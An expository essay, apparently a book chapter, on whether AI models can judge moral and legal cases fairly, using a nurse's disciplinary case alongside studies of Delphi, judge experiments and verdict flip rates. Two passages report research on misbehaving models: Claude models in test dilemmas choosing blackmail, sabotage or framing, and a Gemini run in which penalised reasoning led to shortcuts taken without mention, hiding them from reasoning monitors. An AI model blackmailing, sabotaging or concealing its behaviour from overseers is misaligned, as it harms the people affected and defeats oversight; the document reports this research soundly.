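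Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs. They collected queries that Delphi had got wrong in public, paid crowdworkers to judge them and trained an improved version on the results, which cut the rejections from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a hybrid that breaks a situation into parts and searches for the most consistent combination of Delphi's judgements on each part and verdicts based on ten general moral principles, which somebody has to choose. Given mass genocide "to achieve a greater good", the hybrid can weigh the attractive purpose against the rule not to kill. This approach follows the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that moral principles and judgements about particular cases should correct each other.

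The models that people consult today combine the two ends differently. Developers no longer need a separate moral model, so they train a general one on vast amounts of text, collect ratings of its answers, train a second program to predict those ratings, and use the predictions as rewards in further training. They also train the model on principles they have written. The resulting model can process the manager's whole half page and respond to objections, which Delphi could not do. But Delphi's researchers could look up what the crowdworkers had said about a topic, whereas a general model's verdict on the nurse draws on everything in its training at once.

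### Three raters, one label

Anyone who trains or tests a model on human judgements has to decide what to do when the humans disagree. Suppose three raters read about the nurse, and two answer "wrong" while the third answers "not wrong". If the label is the majority answer, it will be "wrong" and won't show that one rater disagreed.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares people's ethical judgements with those of language models. It uses majority labels from three raters per case only as a point of comparison, not as moral truth. It also keeps the full spread of principles the raters picked to justify their answers, because people can agree on a verdict for different reasons.

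A soft label keeps more of the disagreement. It is a spread of probability over the possible answers, and in the version that Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, use, raters count for more if the method estimates that they are more reliable. Their raters had a related task, which was to mark whether a text expressed a moral concern such as care or fairness. For three raters, the formula is:

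P(k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(y₁ | k) × θ₂(y₂ | k) × θ₃(y₃ | k)

Here k is a possible true answer and πₖ is how common that answer is overall. The term θ₁(y₁ | k) is the probability that rater 1 would give the answer they gave if k were true, and the other two terms are the corresponding probabilities for raters 2 and 3. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Say that both answers are equally common, that A and B are each right 60 per cent of the time, and that C is right 90 per cent of the time:

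| | If "wrong" is true | If "not wrong" is true |
|---|---|---|
| How common the answer is | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A answers "wrong" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B answers "wrong" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C answers "not wrong" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Soft label | 20% | 80% |

The majority label condemns the nurse, while the soft label favours her by four to one, on the same three answers.

The verdict then depends on the estimate that C is right 90 per cent of the time. For a hard decision, someone could check C's past answers against the facts. Skorski and Landowska have no known correct answers to check against, so their method estimates the raters' reliability and the true labels together, starting from a weak assumption that raters are right more often than not. In practice, the method gives raters more weight largely for agreeing with the consensus it is estimating. If most of the raters looked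 down on junior nurses, the method would tend to treat that prejudice as reliability and give less weight to raters who didn't share it.

The formula also assumes that each case has one true answer, which matters when there are many raters. If a hundred people judge the nurse, each with an estimated reliability of 60 per cent, and 60 answer "wrong" and 40 "not wrong", the soft label for "wrong" is 99.97 per cent. That would be sensible if they were all estimating the same fact, such as the temperature on a blurred thermometer. But if they disagree because some put mercy first and others put equal treatment first, the label turns a lasting division into near certainty. Skorski and Landowska had only a few raters for each text, so the effect on their results is probably small. A developer who wants to preserve the division could record that 60 per cent answered "wrong".

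None of these labels shows whether the raters are right. Skorski and Landowska selected posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the human raters had, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases. The raters' labels were therefore open to correction, though the correction was also one person's judgement.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by researchers at Duke University and the University of Guelph, suggests a better target, which is what a person would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. Its example is a surgeon who is called at 3 a.m. and has minutes to decide which patient will receive a kidney. A program could predict what the surgeon would decide if he weren't tired and didn't favour some patients. Most people already accept that ignorance and favouritism distort moral judgement, so this holds them to their own standards. For the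 nurse, it would correct the verdict of a rater who hadn't heard about the family that her colleague turned away. But two raters who know everything and favour nobody can still rank mercy and equal treatment differently, and predicting what each would decide would then give the hospital two verdicts.

### The standard in the developer's documents

Developers' written principles partly settle what the raters leave open. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The stated aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

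In the nurse's case, these values conflict. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the intent available to the model is the manager's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new passage on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Here those conversations would be the manager's, so the model's picture of the dispute may become more one-sided as it learns more about its user. The nurse is considered mainly under care, which covers the circumstances of those affected and relevant professional norms. Human agency, which means helping people to understand and choose for themselves, might favour setting out the considerations and leaving the verdict to the manager.

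A model that followed all five values perfectly would still have to decide whether mercy or equal treatment came first that night. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The revised Spec is also a target that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. In both cases a private company writes the standard, which raises questions about its authority to do so as well as about what the standard says.

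After writing a principle down, developers still have to instil it in the model. Kutasov and colleagues describe one way to do this. They divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user asks for help with a difficult problem. Claude then drafted an answer, checked it against the relevant section and rewrote it to fit. The finished conversations became training data.

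Researchers tested such training by placing older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. One model misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The conversations about users' problems did at least as well with far less text, even though in them the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The rewriting was crucial, since without it the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

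Good conduct carried over best from training that gave reasons and looked least like the test. Training on near copies of the test improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

This is encouraging for machine judges, but only indirectly, because Kutasov and his colleagues measured whether the model itself behaved well, not whether it judged other people well. The two could even conflict. In the most effective advice conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or getting round oversight, and the AI's answer followed the constitution. The nurse at midnight was in a similar position. Developers have good reason to want an AI that is very reluctant to break rules on its own initiative. If that reluctance carried over to its verdicts, the model would judge the nurse more harshly than a person would, because of a caution meant for the AI's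 own actions. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a hospital would want to check.

It is also unclear how far any of this training carries over to new situations. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also from Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and his colleagues reported the methods that worked best out of many they tried. Together, they mean that a developer can't assume that a model trained to weigh reasons well in copyright disputes will also do so on a hospital ward.

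### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The model gives the manager reasons with its answer. It might recommend a quiet word because the nurse had only minutes to decide and nobody senior to ask. These reasons may not describe how the model arrived at its verdict, though the manager will naturally assume they do.

If the model states its verdict first, it produces the reasons afterwards, as a likely continuation of a text that already contains the verdict. It would probably have produced fluent reasons for a formal warning too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the verdict, though it may not in a given case.

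*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was largely solved. The penalty had changed what the model wrote more than what it did, and Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

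The run concerned shortcuts rather than moral verdicts, and it shows only that written reasoning can become misleading under one kind of pressure. But the same pressure could easily arise with a machine judge. Suppose the hospital notices that the model keeps citing nurses' junior rank as a reason for harsher sanctions, and has the developer penalise any reasoning that mentions rank. The model would probably stop mentioning rank but might still favour harsher sanctions for junior nurses, and the hospital would have lost the evidence that rank was the reason.

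Written reasoning may also become less informative even without such a mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is one reason Lindsey's team now works on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

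Human judges have the same weakness, and Cox's judge, who flips a coin and then publishes confident reasons, is an extreme case. One advantage of a model is that the hospital can rerun the same case with a single fact changed. If the model's stated reason for leniency is that the nurse had nobody senior to ask, the manager can add a senior colleague on call and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the stated reason probably mattered. Otherwise, the other reasons may have been enough, or the model may have relied on something it never mentioned.

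## How AI verdicts compare with those of human judges

Changing one fact in a case and seeing whether the verdict changes is also a good way to compare a model with human judges. For years, legal researchers have given real judges versions of the same case that differ in a few details, some legally relevant and some not. Researchers can give a model the same versions and compare its decisions with the judges'.

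### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment with 31 US federal judges, based on a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting war crimes by supplying an army that attacked civilians. The appeal depended on whether such help is a crime only if it is "specifically directed" at the crimes. Each judge had an hour to decide alone whether to uphold the conviction.

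The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant, making four versions of the case. Some judges received an earlier decision by the tribunal that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction. The rest received one that required it, which supports overturning the conviction. In two versions, the defendant was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission. In the other two, he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

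The design contrasts two theories of judging: formalism, which is deciding by the legal materials alone, and realism, which is letting moral, social or practical reasons shape the result. A formalist should follow the precedent whoever the defendant is, while a realist might rule for Horvat even when the precedent supports his conviction.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, running each version of the case 25 times for 100 decisions. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words long, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so it worked from summaries it had written itself. Posner and Saran first posted their results in January 2025, and the published paper adds newer models.

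The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, worked out from the group differences and regression results in the published version:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

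The groups differed most over Horvat when the precedent supported convicting him. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, as did nearly all the students, but most of the judges overturned it. Posner and Saran conclude that the model and the students are formalists and the judges are realists.

The evidence for this is weaker than the labels suggest. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, with only about eight in each, so the finding of leniency towards Horvat is based on a handful of people. The judges also upheld convictions more often when the precedent favoured overturning them, which fits neither theory. GPT-4o was only a moderate formalist, since it upheld about three quarters of the convictions that it should have overturned under the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased towards upholding, perhaps because appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review.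 The students followed the precedent more closely than the model did.

GPT-4o also wasn't very stable. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed, although the overall pattern held.

The judges and GPT-4o all had to explain their decisions, and none of them mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. Three judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction but then voted to overturn it, apparently by mistake, while GPT-4o never contradicted itself like this. The judges' failure to mention sympathy matters more than these mistakes, because language models learn how judges decide from the written record. If Horvat's remorse did influence the judges, they left it out of that record.

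### Trying to make the model a realist

Posner and Saran tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its predictions hardly differed between versions.

The researchers then told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because human judges often do. The model mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but did not accept it as an excuse. His remorse still had no measurable effect on its decisions, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. On average, the model's decisions moved slightly closer to the judges', though not because they had become more lenient.

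Posner and Saran's most revealing attempt used Lon Fuller's 1949 story in which five fictional judges, each with a different philosophy of law, rule on the case of trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Its ruling as a realist didn't match its own description of how a realist would rule. It gave moral and practical reasons for applying the precedent, but didn't address whether such reasons might count against applying it.

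GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect after only one change of role, when it was asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards how the human judges behaved. By their own description, however, the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges had tended to agree with it less often.

Posner and Saran think the most likely explanation is that the model learned the "official story" of law, told in textbooks and most published judgments, in which judges find the rule and apply it. Another possibility is that OpenAI trained the model to respect the law. The failed prompts show that a hospital couldn't make GPT-4o a realist by adding "be humane" to its instructions, but they don't prove that a language model can't be one. A developer could change what the model learns about law or whether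 it is trained to respect it.

Newer models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran tested six more, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025, each at two settings for the randomness of its answers. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 was more lenient at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting and showed no effect at the other. Sympathy had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro at either setting.

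All the models except GPT-4.1 decided more like students than like judges, but Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the test, didn't resemble either group much. Its rates differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o's had differed from the judges' by only 21.

### A car crash and the law of two states

A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) next chose a routine one. *Silicon Formalism* repeats an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A woman suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge only has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which at the time capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

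Klerman and Spamann tested how judges choose which state's law applies to a car accident involving two friends. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which friend deserved more sympathy. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, so a judge there only needs to know where the car crashed. South Dakota instead has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated the South Dakota answer as settled too. They counted the law of the state where both friends lived at the time of the crash as correct, because South Dakota's highest court had decided two similar cases that way.

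The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when Posner and Saran ran the test in 2025, followed it in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and GPT-4o had scored 90 per cent. Sympathy did not significantly affect the decisions of the judges or any of the models. GPT-5 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because it couldn't identify the experiment when asked and several times credited it to the wrong scholar.

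The human judges' 52 per cent combines results from two legal tests. Of the 13 judges who had to apply Wyoming's rule, 10 got it right. Of the 48 who had to apply South Dakota's standard, 22 gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer. Courts applying it must weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, and the materials allowed for exceptions. If they are right, some of the 26 "errors" were reasonable judgements, and only the 13 judges who applied Wyoming's rule can be clearly compared with GPT-5.

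This doesn't justify all 26 judges' decisions. In 14 of them, the judge made a clear mistake on a hard question by considering where the two friends lived at the time of the trial, when the legally relevant time was that of the accident. One judge, whose opinion Posner and Saran quote as a defensible reading of the standard, also suggested that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, although according to the file he had lived there all his life. GPT-5 made no such mistakes. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably do better in a real court.

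D'Amato was right that a machine could answer this kind of question. He wanted to start computers on such questions because he thought little was at stake, though here the answer was worth half a million dollars to the injured woman. On this evidence, a hospital could reasonably ask a model whether its visiting policy has an exception for dying patients, and have somebody check the answer against the policy.

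The experiment also shows why agreement with humans is a poor test. Because GPT-5 always gave the legally correct answer, it agreed with the judges exactly as often as they followed the law. Its 200 decisions therefore score 100 per cent against the law and about 52 per cent against the judges. GPT-4.1 decided differently from the judges, although it might look the most human of the models because it followed the law in 50 per cent of runs, almost the same rate as theirs. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, whereas the judges followed the law more often under the rule. It had apparently applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's instructions.

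### Whether a good judge decides like a student

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o is a better judge than the human judges. They argue that the model decided much as the law students did, so anyone who thinks it is the better judge must also think that students are better judges than professionals. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, as reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

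Most people wouldn't want a law student to decide their case, but the reason may have little to do with this experiment. Students lack experience of witnesses, lawyers, procedure and the consequences of a ruling. The experiment tested none of that, because it gave everyone agreed facts and a single legal question. If a medical student and a senior surgeon both know that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and only the surgeon prescribes it, the student is right. Posner and Saran can conclude that the AI judges worse because it decides like a student only if they also assume that the professional judges were wise to depart from the law. Formalists deny this, so the comparison with students can't settle their dispute with realists.

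The judges' departures in the war-crimes case don't look especially wise. Remorse is a good reason for a lighter sentence, but it has little to do with whether a man helped to commit a crime years earlier. Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as a sign that he never had the guilty state of mind, though no judge gave that reason. In the experiment, the remorseful defendant, Horvat, was a Croat and the defiant one was a Serb, so judges who were lenient to Horvat may have been responding to his remorse, his nationality or both.

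The car crash case offers better support for realism. The judges chose the law with the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law as Klerman and Spamann read it called for the cap in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that some of them thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages. In Wyoming, both judges who wrongly avoided the cap wrote that public policy justified an exception. In 2019, after the experiment, the Supreme Court of Kansas ruled the state's cap unconstitutional because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. A judge who resisted the cap in 2017 could claim to have seen a real defect in the law before the court recognised it, while GPT-5 would have kept applying the cap until somebody else removed it.

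This evidence is also thin. The judges' dislike of the cap may be a chance result in a small sample, and nearly all of those who departed from South Dakota's standard gave other reasons, many of them mistaken. A judge who reaches a fair outcome by misreading where the parties lived has done so by luck. Posner and Saran's argument about students is less convincing than their concession that no objective standard exists for deciding whether the model or the judges did better.

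It also reveals a problem with training a machine to judge as people do. If Posner and Saran read the human judges correctly, the judges decided partly on grounds they didn't state. A perfect copy would have to do the same, reaching its decisions as a legal realist would but explaining them in formalist terms. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept that from a machine, so imitating human judges more closely would make the problem worse.

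The two experiments don't show how a formalist model would treat the nurse. In both, the law made sympathy irrelevant, so a judge was right to ignore it. If the hospital's policy is to judge whether a nurse acted reasonably, the dying man, the late hour and the lack of anyone to ask are all relevant, and even a formalist has to weigh them. The verdict on her would depend on how the model applies that standard.

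### What counts as reasonable

Many legal rules use reasonableness as a standard, and judges often have to guess what ordinary people would think reasonable without asking any of them. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes that judges consult an AI model, much as they would look up a word in a dictionary. This works only if models have learned how ordinary people judge, rather than what law books prescribe.

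Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, repeated three published studies of lay judgement with language models as the participants, collecting nearly 10,000 decisions. Each decision came from a fresh session with no memory of the others, so the model couldn't adjust its answers to make them consistent across two versions of a case. The studies were useful because ordinary people depart from the textbooks in odd ways. When they decide whether someone was careless, they care more about whether others do the same thing than about whether a precaution would have been worth its cost. They think a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about something that matters more to the person deceived. They also think hidden fees are more enforceable than they are fair. The models reproduced all three patterns.

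The AI models were worse at judging how much each factor matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others. This is a serious weakness for a soft decision, since the nurse's panel disagrees mainly about how much mercy and equal treatment should count.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared the amounts that AI models and people consider reasonable. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 25 questions, 20 times each, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About 250 people answered the same questions, and another 250 gave the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement, with no typical answer wildly different from the human one.

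That is too generous. On 23 of the 25 questions, the models' answers had a detectably different distribution from people's. Some of the typical answers were far apart too:

| Question | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person may wait for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
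| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for a competitor | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues interpret answers like these as favouring governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to detect such a bias. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, so some of the gap between the models' answers and people's may exist because the models recalled this rule while people relied on their sense of fairness. If so, the models still failed to answer the question, but fixing that would take a different approach from fixing political bias.

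The same thing may have happened with the landlord question. Nearly every model answered 24 hours, a figure that some tenancy laws also use, while people's answers varied. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. Models gave similarly uniform answers about the price of a demonstration permit and the number of data breaches a technology company may have in a year.

Uniform answers reduce noise but, like a majority label, they hide disagreement among people. A second model's opinion is also less useful because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If the hospital asked five models about the nurse and all five recommended a warning, the last four answers might add little to the first, and the manager could mistake the agreement for strong confirmation.

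Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other people. However, the tests used thousands of computer-generated samples, which can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. The result merits further study, but it does not yet give us reason to think that models would judge a young nurse by an older man's standards.

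Even perfect agreement with the public would settle only part of the matter, because "reasonable" can mean what people usually accept or what they ought to accept. If most people think it reasonable for hospitals to turn families away at night, a model's verdict that it is reasonable is correct in the first sense, but a daughter turned away at the door wants to know whether people ought to accept the practice.

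### Two gaps

Some judges have begun to experiment with AI. In a 2024 insurance dispute, the US appeal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline. He described the answer as helpful, although the outcome of the case didn't depend on it.

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models aren't ready for such work because of two gaps. The reliability gap is about whether the method gives consistent results. They compare asking a chatbot once to running a survey with one participant and improvised questions. When they reworked their opponents' own examples, small changes to the model, its settings or the question often changed which side would win. The epistemic gap is about whether the method measures the right thing, since even a large, flawless survey of people who buy breakfast cereal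 wouldn't reveal the temperature of the sun.

Better models can narrow the reliability gap, and on some questions they already have. GPT-4o changed a quarter of its war-crimes decisions when Posner and Saran ran them again, while GPT-5 gave the same decision every time in the car-crash case, even after they reworded its instructions to say that it was in an experiment. But that is a single case with a fairly clear answer, and a model can be consistent there and erratic where the considerations are evenly balanced. Two hundred runs of one model also show only how consistent that model is, so they can't be counted as the opinions of two hundred judges.

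Improving the models does less to close the epistemic gap, because somebody first has to decide what a model should measure. For "landscaping", it should measure how people use the word, which surveys can check. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people who had answered similar questions of legal interpretation and found at best a moderate correlation, though a later model might do much better. For "blameworthy", it isn't clear what to compare the model with. The candidates include the public, professional judges, moral philosophers, the hospital's past panels and the people affected, and they disagree with one another.

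Grimmelman and colleagues are especially critical of inferring, as some enthusiasts do, that a model's reasoning must be sound because its opinion is persuasive. When people wrote legal opinions, a convincing one was decent evidence of legal thinking, because writing it took a lot of that thinking. A language model can produce a convincing opinion without it, so the quality of the writing is much weaker evidence.

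### Blind ratings of moral advice

The same caution applies to the experiments in which AI does best. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues showed 299 US adults pairs of short explanations of why some act was or wasn't wrong. University students had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had written the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's explanations better on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, participants identified the computer's explanation more often than expected by chance, possibly because it was better.

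*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, a more demanding comparison than undergraduates. The researchers took dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, and had GPT-4o answer them too. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

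These results are an achievement for the models. The raters didn't know a machine was involved, so their scores reflect the text itself. The results make it hard to argue that AI moral advice is obviously shallow or that people would find it repellent. They also suggest that many people would accept such advice. Aharoni and his colleagues see this as a danger as well as a success, since people might accept bad advice just as readily.

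As with Delphi's accuracy scores, however, a high rating for correctness shows only that people agreed. A columnist may score lower for telling readers something true that they would rather not hear. The raters also had nothing at stake, since they were judging a piece of writing about strangers. The nurse would be reading a verdict on herself, and she might notice at once that it left out the two calls she had made to find a senior colleague.

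*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee observed that rulings by the most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1, could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, but it found missing or misplaced reasoning, wrongly composed panels of judges and a citation of an article that doesn't exist. The models' factual correctness averaged 72 per cent, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40 per cent.

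Those models are more than a year old, and GPT-5 made no such errors in the car-crash case, which suggests that newer models would make fewer of them. The examiners' advantage over ordinary readers will be harder to reproduce for moral verdicts, because it came from being able to look up the article and find that it wasn't there. A reader who suspects that a verdict on the nurse gives too little weight to mercy has no such source to check, and strangers would probably give a well-written warning high marks whether or not the nurse deserved it.

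## Whether the verdict survives a retelling of the case

A model should reach the same verdict on the nurse however the story is told, as long as the facts are the same. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after an alteration that shouldn't matter. It is useful because nobody can look up how much weight mercy deserves, and researchers can measure the flip rate, like noise in human judges, without knowing the right answer. However, a low rate doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

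### Twelve versions of the same quarrel

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 of these posts from early 2025 and had one AI model rewrite each in up to eleven ways. Four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged every version. They could blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. They made 129,156 judgements on the rewritten posts alone.

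| Kind of change | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Change the weather, or remove one sentence | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | Tell the story in the third person, or without the forum's slang | 24.3% |

A model's verdict can change by chance even when the post stays the same, so the researchers ran each original post three times. GPT-4.1's verdicts varied across the three runs on 3.9 per cent of posts and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4 per cent, with an average of 8.3 per cent across the four models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more than rerunning the model does, but that changes of viewpoint have a clearly larger effect. Even GPT-4.1 changed 17.2 per cent of its verdicts when the viewpoint changed.

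The comparison makes the models look slightly too stable. The 3.9 per cent figure comes from three runs, which have more chances to disagree than a single rerun does, so it overstates how often one new run of GPT-4.1 would give a different answer. The model's flip rate for surface edits was higher still, at 7.3 per cent, so surface details such as the weather may matter a little.

The viewpoint result is more worrying. Retelling the case in the third person flipped 27.3 per cent of verdicts, but retelling it in the first person without the forum's language still flipped 21.3 per cent. One such change turned "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The researchers also adapted their instructions to the format of each version, so the wording of the question may explain part of the effect. Either explanation would still leave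 the nurse with a problem, because sheha no control over how the manager phrases the question. Of all flips after a rewrite, 58 per cent changed whether the writer was to blame at all.

Attempts at persuasion sometimes backfired. In one post, a man whose girlfriend became anxious from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, and one called him "paternalistic". A nurse who ended her statement with a firm defence might similarly be judged more harshly than one who ended with a question.

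The researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict, requesting it before the explanation, after it, or with the instructions moved to a separate message that developers use to set up a model. The verdicts matched across these methods only 67.6 per cent of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied, but their figures don't quite support this. This part of the study used 1,200 texts, with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. More than half of the verdicts on the original posts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable, so the smaller sample had an unusually large share of unstable cases.

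Still, no moral reason depends on whether the explanation comes first. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to moral dilemmas changed even when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

The answers changed most when the researchers sent the story with no instructions, which is closer to the way many people use a chatbot. The share that blamed the writer fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and about a fifth of the answers reached no verdict. Most of the rest offered support and practical advice. A manager who asks "Was she wrong?" and a nurse who only describes her night may therefore get very different impressions of the same model.

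### How close the model finds the case

Running the same case repeatedly also shows how settled a model is on its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure this with normalised entropy, which describes how widely the verdicts spread over the possible answers:

NE = −(1 / ln K) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. Verdicts that never occur add nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs divide equally among all K verdicts.

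Suppose the hospital runs the nurse's case 15 times with five possible verdicts. Twelve runs blame the nurse and three blame no one, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

NE = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) / ln 5 = (0.179 + 0.322) / 1.609 ≈ 0.31

On 200 of the Reddit posts, the average score ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. A single dissenting run out of 15 would give a score of about 0.15, so on most posts each model reached the same verdict in all or nearly all of its runs.

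The measure helps predict which verdicts will flip when a case is rewritten. At a normalised entropy of about 0.05, a rewrite had a 15 to 25 per cent chance of changing the verdict, depending on the model. At 0.4, the chance was 35 to 55 per cent. A hospital could run every case 15 times at little cost and send those with divided verdicts straight to a panel.

It would still miss some fragile cases, because a flip rate of 15 to 25 per cent is high for verdicts on which the runs almost always agreed. The model can consistently give one verdict for one telling of a case and just as consistently give the opposite verdict for another. The formula also ignores how far apart the verdicts are. A 12 to 3 split between "the nurse was at fault" and "everyone was at fault" also scores 0.31, although the nurse bears some blame under both.

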